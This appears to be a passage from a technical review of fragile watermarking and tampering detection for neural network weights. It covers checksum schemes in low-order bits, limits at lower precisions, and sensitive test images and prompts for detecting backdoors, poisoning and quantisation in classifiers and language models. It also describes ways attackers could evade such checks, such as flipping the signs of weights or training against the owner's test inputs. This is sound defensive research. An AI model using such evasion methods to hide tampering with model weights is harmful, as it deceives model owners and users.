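Gao and colleagues start from two simple designs that fail. If the owner sets the last bit of every weight to 1, an attacker can change the weights and set the last bits back to 1. If the owner stores the same 16 bits in both halves of each weight, a mismatch reveals damage but doesn't show which half is wrong. An attacker can also make the same change to both halves. The check therefore has to link different weights in a way the attacker can't reproduce.

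Their scheme shuffles the weights of a layer with a secret key and arranges them in a circle. It protects 11 bits of each weight: the sign, the eight exponent bits that set its size, and the first two bits of the fraction, which holds the significant digits. It then fills the last 20 bits with two checks. The mutual check combines the weight's protected bits with those of the previous weight in the circle and with the key, using XOR, which can be undone by applying it again. The self-check is the remainder after dividing the preceding 23 bits, read as a number, by 512. The paper describes the mutual check as eight bits long, but it must be 11 bits long to bring the total to 20 check bits, recover the 11 protected bits and give the stated miss rate of 1 in 2²⁰.

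If the self-check shows that weight n is damaged but weight n + 1 is intact, the checker can recover the protected bits of n from the mutual check of n + 1, the protected bits of n + 1 and the key. The recovered value is coarse because it includes only two fraction bits. Repair fails if n + 1 is also damaged. If an attacker randomly alters a share p of the weights, about p² of all the weights will be beyond repair, or 4% of the layer when p is 20%. This helps explain the paper's finding that repair worked well up to about 20% damage in the larger networks. The test altered only the first layer, with random values.

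Overwriting 20 bits can do a lot of harm, so Gao and colleagues use the bit just before them to compensate. They compute the gradient of the loss for each weight, set this bit to move the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and keep the adjustment if accuracy improves. The table shows the accuracy of four small classifiers in percent.

| Model | Unmarked | Zhao and colleagues, 12 bits | Gao and colleagues, 20 bits, before correction | After correction |
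|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 97.65 | 97.65 | 97.54 | 97.82 |
| AlexNet | 97.49 | 97.49 | 97.63 | 98.63 |
| ResNet18 | 71.89 | 71.88 | 64.16 | 72.06 |
| ResNet50 | 73.93 | 73.62 | 58.27 | 74.01 |

The corrected figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the algorithm uses test-set accuracy to decide which adjustments to keep. The drop before correction is more informative. Gao and colleagues attribute it to small errors growing from layer to layer, which is a reason for caution with a Transformer that has dozens of blocks.

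The claim of 100% detection also assumes that an attacker changes weights at random. The remainder after dividing a binary number by 512 is its last nine bits, and here all nine belong to the mutual check. Taken literally, the self-check therefore does not cover the sign, the exponent or the protected fraction bits. An attacker could flip the sign of every weight in a layer without setting off either check, because flipping the same bit in both neighbours leaves their XOR unchanged. The paper allows another hash function in place of the remainder, and an owner should choose one that needs a secret key and also covers the neighbouring weight.

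### Fewer bits to spare

These schemes rely on 32-bit weights, which have many unimportant digits. Flipping the last bit of a number with f fraction bits changes it by at most one part in 2ᶠ, so the possible change from hiding a bit grows quickly as formats get smaller.

| Format | Stored fraction bits | Largest change from flipping the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.00001% |
| float16 | 10 | 0.1% |
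| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.8% |
| Common 8-bit float (E4M3) | 3 | 12.5% |
| 4-bit integer | None | One whole step, such as from 2 to 3 |

The bfloat16 format, common for language models, has the same sign and exponent bits as float32 but only the first seven fraction bits. Converting a model from float32 to bfloat16 therefore erases every mark in the lower 16 bits. It removes all 12 bits that Zhao and colleagues use and 16 of the 20 that Gao and colleagues use. Converting back to float32 fills the missing bits with zeros. If the owner releases the model in bfloat16, they have to embed the mark in the bfloat16 weights.

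A bfloat16 weight doesn't have room for the repair schemes, because protecting 11 of its 16 bits leaves only five. Five check bits would miss a random change once in 32 attempts, compared with about once in a million for 20 bits, and five bits couldn't hold a copy of another weight's 11 protected bits. Every marked weight would also have only two reliable fraction bits, fewer than an 8-bit float.

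In histogram shifting, moving the third decimal digit up by one often gives a number that bfloat16 can't represent, so the owner would have to shift the binary fraction instead. But bfloat16's seven fraction bits allow only 128 values, and a matrix with 16.8 million weights will almost certainly use them all, leaving no empty value to shift into. The owner could avoid this by using a small group of weights or by treating the whole 16-bit pattern as one integer.

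A plain digest needs far less space. Hiding 256 bits means overwriting the last bit of 256 out of 7 billion weights, which changes only half of those 256 on average. The digest must be computed without those bits and protected by a signature or secret key. As precision falls, a separate check on every weight therefore becomes impossible long before a check on the whole model does.

The same holds for integers. Images consist of integers too, and *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) lists floating-point weights as one of the main differences between marking networks and marking images. Quantisation removes that difference, but marking the quantised weights adds to the rounding error. If neighbouring levels are s apart, rounding gives errors spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, with a mean square of s²/12. Overwriting the last bit afterwards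 moves half of the weights by a full step, which raises the mean square sevenfold to 7s²/12.

An owner who still has the unrounded weights can do better by rounding each one to the nearest integer that ends in the required bit. The errors then range from −s to s, with a mean square of s²/3, four times that of ordinary rounding. This is the basic idea of quantisation index modulation. Either method would be harmless for 256 weights, but marking every weight of a 4-bit model would add a lot of noise to weights that have little precision left. Many 4-bit formats also store a 16-bit scale for each group of weights, and the low-order bits of these scales could carry the mark. With 128 weights per group, a model with 7 billion weights has about 55 million scales.

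### Choosing weights in a Transformer

The channel ranking of Guan and colleagues needs a replacement in a Transformer, because a feed-forward neuron produces one value per token and has no feature map to average. Averaging over all the tokens of a text would be misleading for a neuron that responds strongly to one rare word. Its average would be near zero for almost every text, so its entropy would be low, and the mark would go into the weights that handle that word.

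In attention, the entropy of a single query entry may not even be a property of the model. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) shows that an owner can replace the query matrix W_Q by W_Q P and the key matrix W_K by W_K(Pᵀ)⁻¹, for any invertible matrix P. The match between queries and keys stays the same, since

(X W_Q P)(X W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹)ᵀ = X W_Q P P⁻¹ W_Kᵀ Xᵀ = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ,

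where X holds the vectors entering the layer. The individual query entries, however, can look completely different, and so can their entropies. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of entries. In those models P can only rotate and scale the pairs, but this is still enough to change the ranking.

A better measure is the effect of a mark on the layer's output. Changing a weight by Δ changes the output by Δ times the input that the weight multiplies, so the owner can run sample texts through the model, record the typical size of each input, and pick weights where this product is small. Some quantisation methods rank weights in a similar way. In a U-Net denoiser, the convolutional feature maps change with the prompt and the noise level, so the sample would have to cover both.

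Measuring the output also helps keep the mark away from outliers. A few activations in a language model are often far larger than the rest, and a small change to a weight that multiplies one of them can have a large effect. A few weights are outliers themselves, and in some models setting a single one to zero ruins the generated text.

Outlier weights cause particular trouble for marks in transform coefficients. In a Walsh-Hadamard block with 1,023 bfloat16 weights of about 0.02 and one of about 3, rounding the large weight can shift every coefficient by up to 0.00024, about seven times the typical combined effect of rounding all the others. The mark would have to be strong enough to withstand this shift, which would make it less sensitive to tampering with the small weights. Abuadbba and colleagues had trouble with weights of very different sizes when converting coefficients to integers,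 and based the multiplier on the largest order of magnitude in the model. An owner could leave the outliers out of the blocks, but would then need another check for some of the most important weights in the model.

The embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, can be a convenient place for a check because the owner can choose rows for rare tokens. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, put an ownership mark there because they expected marks in the attention or feed-forward layers to harm performance. But many smaller models, including Gemma-2B, one of the three they tested, also use this matrix to score possible next tokens. Changing a rare token's row there changes that token's score at every step, even in texts where it never appears. Some software saves a shared matrix once and some saves it twice, so the checker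 has to treat the two layouts as equivalent and, when there are two copies, confirm that they match.

### Rewrites that break a mark

A thief can erase an ownership mark with a function-preserving rewrite and keep using the model. The usual problem with a fragile mark is a false alarm after a permitted rewrite.

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* finds at least four levels of a Transformer where the order of elements can change. The most far-reaching reordering applies to the entries of the token vectors and requires matching changes to nearly every matrix in the model. An owner can also multiply a normalisation layer's gains by some factors and divide the next matrix by the same factors.

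Any of these rewrites produces the wrong hash in Guan and colleagues' scheme, provided the digest can still be read. Gao and colleagues' scheme would give more information about reordering. Each weight keeps all its bits, so the self-checks pass, but nearly all the mutual checks fail because the weights have new neighbours. A checker who saw this pattern could reasonably suspect a harmless rewrite. Rescaling changes the bits themselves, so it would look like widespread damage.

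Guo and colleagues undo reordering by comparing the suspect model's embedding matrix with the original and matching the parts that point in the most similar directions. This method works well for proving ownership, since the owner has the original and a thief may have changed the weights slightly. It is little use for a fragile mark, because a checker who has the original weights can restore the order and compare every number. A self-contained check needs a standard order that anyone can work out from the suspect model alone.

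### Using the order as a carrier

The order of neurons can also hold information. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, stores 64 bytes in a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights by reordering its neurons, or 32 bytes by changing the query and key matrices. The message is meant to prove ownership, and reading it requires the original weights.

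An order can store a long message. *TokenMark* (2024), another ownership scheme, points to the 768! ways to arrange the 768 entries of a token vector in a base-size Transformer, enough in principle to encode about 6,259 bits. *TokenMark* also shows that a reordered model learns the same things in training as the original, in the new order. A message stored in the order would therefore survive fine-tuning, which is useful for ownership but means that the order alone can't serve as a fragile mark. The mark becomes fragile only if the message depends on the exact weights.

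The following construction is an illustration, not a published scheme. It uses one feed-forward layer of a model like the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has 11,008 neurons per layer.

1. Hash each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and sort the neurons by their hashes. The result is the same whatever order they were in before.
2. Use a secret key to compute a 32-byte digest of the sorted layer and all the model's other weights.
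3. Read the digest as a number and use it to choose an order for the first 58 neurons in the sorted list. They have 58! possible orders, about 2.3 × 10⁷⁸, while a 32-byte digest has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷.
4. Rearrange the layer accordingly, along with the matching rows and columns of the neighbouring matrices.

To check the model, someone with the key sorts the neurons again, recomputes the digest and compares it with the number encoded in the order. Changing any weight changes the digest. The 32-byte digest would take up half the space Fernandez uses. A 64-byte digital signature would fill it exactly and let anyone with the owner's public key check the model. In the construction above, a signature would need 99 neurons.

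This carrier doesn't use low-order bits, so it could work in a 4-bit model. The owner would have to mark the model after quantising it and keep weights that share a scale together. If the scales cover groups of 128 neurons, the layer has 86 groups, and the owner can reorder whole groups. Their order can still hold the 32-byte digest, but a 64-byte signature would need a second layer.

The weakness is that reordering the neurons a second time destroys the message. A host might do this for speed, and an attacker could do it to cause false alarms until the owner started ignoring them. An owner who had kept a copy of the digest could recognise a harmless reordering, because the sorted weights would still match, but would then have no need to hide the digest in the weights.

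Sorting doesn't help with rescaling or with mixed query and key entries either, since both change the numbers that go into the digest. The owner could define a standard scale, for example by giving each neuron's incoming weights a total length of one, but rounding would still leave small differences, and any difference changes the hash. The scheme also has to skip identical neurons, such as those that pruning has set entirely to zero, because nobody can tell what order they are in. The marked model adds up its numbers in a different order, which changes the outputs very slightly, so the owner should record any answers for a black-box check after marking.

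### Tests on Transformers

Few published studies test white-box fragile marks on Transformers, diffusion denoisers or 4-bit weights. The classifiers in this section are small by comparison. ResNet50, for example, has about 25 million weights. The model furthest from image classification is the sentiment classifier of Abuadbba and colleagues, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time.

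Recent work on marking language model weights is mostly about ownership, the focus of the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025). Guo and colleagues designed their mark to survive fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, changes that a fragile mark may need to detect, and tested it on Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) extends robust marks to models that send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks.

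*AttestLLM* (2025) is the method most similar to a fragile mark. It checks language models on users' devices and can verify each layer separately. The owner feeds secret trigger texts to the model, multiplies a layer's activations by a secret matrix, and adjusts the weights until the result matches a chosen signature. Quantisation disturbs the signature, so the owner repairs it afterwards. Because integer weights don't allow ordinary gradient steps, *AttestLLM* estimates which way to move them by trying small changes.

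*AttestLLM* shows that an owner can embed a signature in the quantised layers of a large language model. But its training makes the signature robust, so a modified model may still pass the check. A fragile version would need signatures that break reliably when the weights change slightly. It would also need tests of how often the signatures survive a backdoor or light fine-tuning.

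## Finding inputs that react to small weight changes in image classifiers

To check a hosted classifier, the owner needs sensitive inputs, meaning pictures whose labels will probably change if anyone alters the weights. The published methods rely on two ideas. One is to find pictures where the output has a large gradient with respect to the weights, so a small weight change affects the output a lot. The other is to find pictures for which the classifier gives two or more classes almost equal probabilities.

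### Maximising the gradient

A classifier computes an output f(W, x) from its weights W and a picture x. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount ΔW, the output becomes approximately

f(W + ΔW, x) ≈ f(W, x) + (∂f/∂W) · ΔW.

The gradient ∂f/∂W gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The owner doesn't know ΔW in advance but can choose x. He and colleagues therefore define a picture's sensitivity as the sum of the squared gradients over all weights and classes,

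S(x) = ‖∂f/∂W‖²,

and search for pictures that make it as large as possible. They treat the change in the output as proportional to the gradient's size, which isn't true of every ΔW. A change at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect at all. But it is true on average. If the changes to individual weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared change in the output is σ²S(x).

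The search starts from an ordinary photograph and repeatedly adjusts its pixels in the direction that raises S. It keeps every pixel within the valid range and stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the picture has changed too much. He et al. include only the last layer's weights in W, because all the attacks they knew of modified that layer. This assumption fails for LoRA in large models, since an adapter on an attention matrix does not change the last layer. The pictures might still react to such an adapter, but the search does not optimize for this.

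The chain rule shows why the chosen pictures should together activate as many neurons as possible. If a neuron outputs α, and the weight w connects it to a unit u in the next layer, then ∂f/∂w = (∂f/∂u) · α, which is zero when α is zero. α is often zero in classifiers that use ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. He and colleagues generate 100 candidates and first pick the one that activates the most neurons. They then repeatedly add the picture that activates the most neurons that the earlier picks did not. In their face-recognition model, ten pictures chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

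They tested the sensitive pictures on a host that returns only the most probable label. One picture revealed a trojan in the face model in 94.1% of trials, and three revealed it every time. One picture revealed compression from 32 to 8 bits in only 50.3% of trials, but five revealed it in 99.1%. Ordinary pictures detected changes much less often. When the attacker had retrained a traffic-sign model to misread stop signs, two ordinary pictures revealed the change in 10.6% of trials, compared with 92.9% for two randomly chosen sensitive pictures and nearly 100% for two chosen for coverage. If the host returned its three most probable labels, one sensitive picture was enough in all of these tests, because a change in the second or third label also counts.

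### Moving a picture to a boundary

Suppose a classifier scores only two classes, "stop" and "speed limit". Its softmax output then depends only on the margin m, which is the "stop" score minus the "speed limit" score, and the probability of "stop" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The table compares two pictures before and after a weight change that lowers the margin of each by 0.1.

| Picture | Margin before | Probability of "stop" before | Margin after | Probability of "stop" after | Label after |
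|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 3.00 | 95.3% | 2.90 | 94.8% | Stop |
| Picture near the boundary | 0.02 | 50.5% | −0.08 | 48.0% | Speed limit |

Both scores shifted by the same amount, but only the second picture changed its label. Changing the first picture's label would take a shift of more than 3.

The gradient method also tends to move pictures towards the boundary. The slope of p with respect to m is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.05 for the clear photograph. The gradient of p with respect to the weights for "stop" is p(1 − p)h, where h is the input vector to the last layer, so the gradient grows as p approaches 0.5 and as h gets longer. A picture some distance from the boundary can therefore have a large gradient mainly because h is long, and a small change to the weights then alters the probabilities but not the label. If a checker sees only labels,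 it makes sense to aim for the boundary directly.

*AID* (2021) calls its inputs edge-points. According to *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, it was the first method to look for pictures that both activate many neurons and lie near a decision boundary. Using at most four edge-points and only the top label, *AID* detected eight kinds of tampering, including backdoors, poisoned training data and compression, without a false alarm. The survey objects that going through the neurons takes too long in a large model.

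Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, dropped neuron coverage. They train a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into pictures, to minimise

L = L_cla + a · Var(P).

The first term makes the classifier's labels for the generated pictures match a secret list chosen by the owner. The second term, weighted by a, is the variance of the predicted probabilities, which is small when the classes are nearly tied. Without the variance term, the classifier gave one sample picture a probability of 99.8% for a single class. With it, five of the ten classes had probabilities between 14.6% and 14.9%, and a sixth had 24.5%.

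The weight a has to be large. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of four ResNet classifiers, no labels changed with a = 1, but with a = 800, only 23 to 27% of the pictures kept their labels on average. The depth of the network, from 18 to 152 layers, made little difference, while the number of classes mattered more. On a classifier with 100 classes, 68% of the pictures kept their labels on average, even with a = 4,000. The check still worked because a single changed label is enough to reveal tampering.

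A follow-up paper, *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2023), starts from ordinary training pictures and alters them step by step to reduce the variance of the classifier's output probabilities. The idea came from pictures that a classifier repeatedly learns and forgets during training, which have unusually even probabilities. The altered pictures are very close to the originals, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 55 dB on one dataset, which corresponds to a typical change of about half a brightness level out of 255.

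*PublicCheck* (2022) is meant to let a model's users, as well as its owner, check it for tampering. According to *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, it uses a generative model to compress a photograph into a code, then alters the code until the decoded picture gets a different label. *PublicCheck* reports that fewer than ten queries detected every attack tested. The method needs no access to the classifier's weights. In *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, Bai, He and colleagues (2024) doubt that this is much of an advantage, because the owner has the weights anyway and anyone who makes test pictures by querying a hosted model may be querying one that has already been altered. They also found visible flaws in some of *PublicCheck*'s test pictures, such as a distorted eye on a wolf.

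### Catching shifts in every direction

A picture just on the "stop" side of the boundary detects only shifts towards "speed limit". If shifts in both directions are equally likely, it misses half of them, however close it is to the boundary. To avoid this, a tester can add a picture on the other side or find a place where more than two classes meet.

*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) creates pairs of nearly identical images with different labels. A secret key determines a small extra layer that combines the classifier's scores into two. The method adjusts random pixels until these two scores are large and nearly equal, then changes the image in tiny steps until the label flips. It keeps the versions from just before and just after the flip.

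The pairs were very good at detecting backdoors. On a classifier for 102 kinds of flower, 99.2% of them revealed a backdoor, compared with 47.6% of random pairs made with the 2023 method of Yin and colleagues and 48.5% of random pairs of edge-points. They were less good at detecting 8-bit quantisation. Between 44.7% and 79.3% of pairs revealed it, depending on the classifier, and random pairs from both other methods did better in all three tests. This is a serious weakness for checking large models, where quantisation is one of the most likely ways for a host to cheat.

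Checking the pairs also requires more access than most services offer. The checker applies the extra layer to the scores for all the classes, so the host must return all of those scores, not just a label. The host must also accept unrounded pixel values, because the two pictures in a pair are so similar that saving them in an ordinary image file would usually make them identical. On a scale from 0 to 1, the last steps were 0.0001 for one classifier and 0.000001 for the other two, whereas neighbouring brightness levels in such a file are about 0.004 apart. At such small distances, switching to a different graphics card might also flip a label, because processors round differently. The guarantee of zero false alarms therefore holds only if the host's arithmetic matches the owner's closely enough.

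Bai and colleagues instead look for places where K classes meet, and call their method IBSF. It starts from a normal picture, takes the K most probable classes, and adjusts the pixels to maximise

H = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the probability of class i and the sum runs over the K classes. For three or more classes, H is largest when each has a probability of 1/K.

Their proof that a larger K makes a picture more sensitive is less convincing than their experiments. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the predictions before and after tampering, and assume that tampering changes each probability by zero on average. The expected sensitivity then equals the entropy of the original prediction, which is log K where K classes meet. But the formula gives the same log K even if the weights don't change, so it measures how undecided the classifier is rather than its sensitivity to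 tampering.

A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose K classes are nearly tied and a change to the weights shifts their scores at random, with no class favoured. Each class then has a 1/K chance of scoring highest, so the label changes with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. In the hardest tests, Bai and colleagues gave one training picture a wrong label and fine-tuned only the last layer. On a ten-class photograph classifier, a single test picture detected the change 35.7% of the time with K = 2 and 65.2% with K = 10. These rates are lower than the argument predicts, presumably because the pictures weren't exactly at the boundary and the shifts didn't affect all classes equally.

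Using several pictures makes up for much of the difference. If each picture independently has a 65.2% chance of detecting the change, the chance that at least one of five detects it is 99.5%. With five pictures and a large enough K, the method detected every altered model in tests covering six kinds of tampering on three datasets. The method of He and colleagues did slightly better in one comparison, detecting trojans with a single picture when K was 2. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the trojan's large changes to the last layer, which the older method targets.

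They also tested an attacker who makes 1,000 pictures by the same method and trains the altered model to give the original model's answers on them. The attacker's pictures soon stopped detecting any changes, but the detection rate of the owner's own pictures fell by only about 10%. The owner can therefore publish the method as long as the pictures stay secret.

### Altered models and steep boundaries

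*Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents MiSentry. The owner makes a collection of altered models and searches for pictures on which their predictions differ most from the original's, instead of looking for boundaries. The search also keeps the entropy of the predictions within the range found for ordinary pictures, to make the test pictures less conspicuous. MiSentry doesn't assume that tampering shifts the scores at random, but its success depends on how well the collection represents the changes a real host might make.

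Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, return to boundaries and look for steep ones, where a small change to the weights moves the scores a long way. The method minimises

Var(z) − λ‖z‖,

where z holds the K highest scores before softmax and λ sets the balance between the terms. The first term brings the scores together, and the second makes them large. These aims are compatible because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Large scores help because each one is the product of a weight vector and h, plus a constant. A large score therefore usually requires a long h, and a long h magnifies any change to the weights. Gao and colleagues make their scores large for a similar reason. Bai and colleagues also choose pictures that cover different parts of the boundary, which gives the set variety without counting active neurons.

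*The Fingerprinting Paradox* compared five of these methods on the same altered models. It used three classifiers on three datasets and made 30 altered versions of each combination through last-layer fine-tuning, targeted mislabelling, backdoors, flipped bits, quantisation and pruning. The table shows how much more often labels changed for the test pictures than for ordinary pictures.

| Method | What the search looks for | Extra label changes, in percentage points |
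|---|---|---|
| SDBF | Near-equal, large scores | 42.3 |
| IBSF | Several nearly tied classes | 38.7 |
| *PublicCheck* | A change of label | 22.3 |
| MiSentry | Disagreement with altered models | 13.7 |
| He and colleagues | A large gradient | 5.9 |

The boundary methods clearly perform better when the host returns only labels. The last figure is much lower than He and colleagues' own results, but the two aren't directly comparable because the newer study maximised the gradient of a summary of the probabilities for a fixed set of classes. It also measured single pictures, whereas the original paper's best results came from sets chosen for coverage.

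The same study found that unusual sensitivity can make test images easier for a dishonest host to recognise, so an owner has to weigh sensitivity against covertness when choosing them.

### Evidence from Vision Transformers

A Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes the vectors much as a language model processes tokens. It then outputs one score for each class on a fixed list. A ViT is a useful test case because it combines a Transformer's architecture with a classifier's output. If a method fails on a ViT, the architecture is probably the cause. If it works on a ViT but fails on a language model, the more likely causes are the language model's generated output, discrete input or size.

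Neuron coverage is the part of the older methods that depends most on the architecture. He and colleagues count a neuron as inactive if its output is zero or very close to it. For an input of −1, ReLU gives 0, but ViTs normally use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that gives about −0.16. An owner could still apply the rule to a ViT by choosing a cut-off, but the result would depend on an arbitrary number. Losing neuron coverage may not matter much, since smooth activations also leave fewer weights with no effect on the output for a given image. Some newer convolutional networks use smooth activations too, so they have the same problem.

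A standard ViT normalises the vector h just before the last layer, which keeps the length of h within a fairly narrow range. A ResNet has no normalisation layer at that point, so a search can make h much longer by changing the picture. SDBF and the sample pairs of Gao and colleagues both benefit from a long h, so they may gain less on a ViT, though their pictures could still lie near a decision boundary.

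Bai and colleagues generated test pictures for ViT-L-32, a model with 306.5 million weights. Each picture took 8.4 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory on one graphics card, compared with 193 seconds and 14.2 GB for He and colleagues' method. Bai and colleagues reported no detection rate for this model, so the result shows only that the search takes little time and memory.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* measured label changes on a smaller ViT, ViT-B/16, but averaged them with the results for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3. SDBF's average advantage over ordinary pictures was 42.3 points. If it had no advantage on the ViT, its advantage on the two convolutional networks would have to average more than 63 points. This is possible, but it seems more likely that SDBF worked to some extent on all three networks.

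The claim that older schemes don't transfer to Transformers is therefore too broad. The boundary methods need a fixed list of classes and an input the owner can adjust gradually, and a ViT has both. Hu and colleagues say earlier black-box checks fail on language models because the outputs are unstable, and a ViT doesn't have that problem. The owner of a ViT could reasonably start with IBSF or SDBF and measure the detection rate on deliberately altered copies of the model.

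Making all of a classifier's scores equal gets harder as the number of classes grows, whatever the architecture. Gao and colleagues tried to do this in 1,000 steps, and the remaining spread, relative to the average score, was 0.07 with 10 classes, 4.46 with 43 and 41.95 with 102. The three networks also differed in other ways, so the number of classes may not explain the whole increase. IBSF avoids the problem by working with a few classes at a time, and it did well on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An owner could similarly look for a few nearly tied tokens in a language model's vocabulary. Adapting these methods to text would also require replacing the step that alters the picture, which adjusts pixels in IBSF and the method of He and colleagues, and an image's code in *PublicCheck*.

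## Finding prompts that react to small weight changes in language models

Hu and colleagues tested whether two of the classifier methods work on a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 5,000 instructions, 500 of which contained a backdoor, and tried to detect the change with a single prompt. To apply the gradient method of He and colleagues and the method of *PublicCheck*, they treated the model's most probable token at a fixed position as a class label. The table gives the detection rates in percent, including those for RESF, Hu and colleagues' own method.

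| Weights changed | He and colleagues | *PublicCheck* | Unoptimised prompts | RESF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.38 | 11.13 | 23.74 | 89.40 |
| Last three layers | 13.13 | 14.23 | 15.32 | 62.12 |
| LoRA adapter | 12.10 | 12.14 | 14.24 | 42.25 |

Both older methods did worse than unoptimised prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the unoptimised prompts used RESF's statistical test, which can involve sending the same prompt up to 100 times, while the older methods only compare a label. The last two columns use the same test, so the difference between them comes from the prompts. With all weights changed, optimising the prompts raised the detection rate from 23.74% to 89.40%.

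Random sampling alone can't explain detection rates as low as 11% for the older methods, although Hu and colleagues blame it for those methods' failure. They argue that sampling makes an intact model's answer flip, which causes false alarms. But it would also flip altered models' answers, and those flips would count as detections. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for the older methods. The experiment therefore shows that one adaptation works badly on one small model, not that the ideas behind it can't transfer.

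### What changes when the output is text

Random sampling can cause false alarms if a check accepts only one answer. Suppose an intact model answers a prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. A checker who recorded "Yes" as the right answer would wrongly report tampering in 40% of checks. A prompt with two nearly tied answers, the equivalent of an image at a classifier's decision boundary, would raise this to about 50%. A check on sampled text therefore has to compare the answer with a set of acceptable answers, or compare many answers with a recorded distribution.

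Sensitive prompts are also harder to find because they consist of discrete tokens. A program can adjust the vectors that represent the tokens, but the host accepts only text, so the program must then replace each vector with a real token. A prompt built from the nearest tokens may no longer react to small weight changes.

The remaining difficulty is that maximising a gradient requires second derivatives, which take a lot of time and memory to compute. When Bai and colleagues tried it with the gradient over all layers of LLaMA-3-8B, one prompt took 1,017 seconds and 105 GB of memory on two data-centre graphics cards. Their own method, ESF, avoids second derivatives.

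### ESF: looking for a long hidden state

ESF starts from the scores that the model's last layer computes. The score of token i is zᵢ = wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is the token's row of weights and h is the vector that enters the layer, called the hidden state. The derivative of zᵢ with respect to wᵢ is simply h. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the gradient of all the scores with respect to all the last layer's weights therefore has size

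S = √V · ‖h‖.

V is fixed, so the owner can maximise S by finding a prompt that makes h as long as possible. This search requires only first derivatives. For LLaMA-3-8B, the method reduced the time per prompt to 299 seconds and the memory to 66 GB.

Most tampering also changes earlier layers, so Bai and colleagues argue that the sensitivities of all layers rise together. Their proof assumes that each layer passes on at least a fixed fraction of any small change in its input, but real layers don't do this. For example, a matrix that turns 11,008 numbers into 4,096, as in the feed-forward layers of the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, maps many different inputs to the same output. Even where the assumption holds, the proof only sets upper and lower limits on the ratio between two layers' sensitivities, and these limits move further apart with every layer. If each layer doubles the factor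 between them, they are a factor of about a million apart after 20 layers, so doubling the last layer's sensitivity doesn't guarantee that the first layer's rises at all.

The experiments are more convincing. When Bai and colleagues maximised the last layer's gradient on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gradient over all layers rose with it. They also put a backdoor in the last three layers of five models and compared how well ESF and prompts optimised for the full gradient detected it. A single ESF prompt detected 47.6 to 95.8% of the altered models, depending on the model, which was 2 to 15 percentage points less than the full-gradient method. With five prompts, both methods detected nearly all of them.

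### The effect of the final normalisation

The argument about the length of h has a further problem. Most current language models normalise the hidden state just before the last layer. The usual method, RMSNorm, takes a vector u with d entries, divides it by the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain gᵢ. The length of the result is

‖h‖ = √d · √( Σ gᵢ²uᵢ² / Σ uᵢ² ).

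Making u ten times longer has no effect on this. In practice the gains differ, so the search can lengthen h by changing the direction of u to concentrate it in the entries with the largest gains. The length of h can reach at most √d times the largest gain. If all the gains were equal, every prompt would give an h of the same length, and the search would have nothing to maximise. Because the search depends on these differences, the prompts it finds may all concentrate u in the same few entries.

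If the search measures u before normalisation, the length of u can grow freely, but it no longer supports the argument because normalisation removes it before the last layer. A longer u even makes the output less sensitive to changes in earlier layers, since a shift of a given size rotates a long vector less than a short one.

Bai and colleagues call the quantity the output of the penultimate layer, which could mean either u, the vector before normalisation, or the normalised vector. Their plot for Qwen2.5-0.5B shows lengths between about 1,800 and 2,500. This model's vectors have 896 entries, so a normalised vector would have a length of about 30 if the gains were one. Either the gains are very large or the search measured u. ESF's prompts detect tampering, but the theory doesn't fully explain why, so an owner with a different model should test the prompts instead of relying on the formula.

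### A list of 50 allowed tokens

To allow for random sampling, ESF has the owner record the intact model's 50 most probable first output tokens for each prompt. The checker sends the prompt once and reports tampering if the first token of the answer isn't on the list. Temperature doesn't affect the order of the tokens, so the checker will never report tampering for an intact model whose host samples only from the top 50.

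Each prompt misses some changes, so it matters which prompts are used together. Bai and colleagues generate 2,500 prompts for each model and keep the 500 most sensitive. They pick one of these at random and repeatedly add the prompt whose hidden state is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. For a backdoor in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, two prompts chosen this way detected 88.2% of the altered models, compared with 61.6% for two random ESF prompts. If the two random prompts had missed changes independently, they would have detected about 73%, so random prompts evidently tend to miss the same changes.

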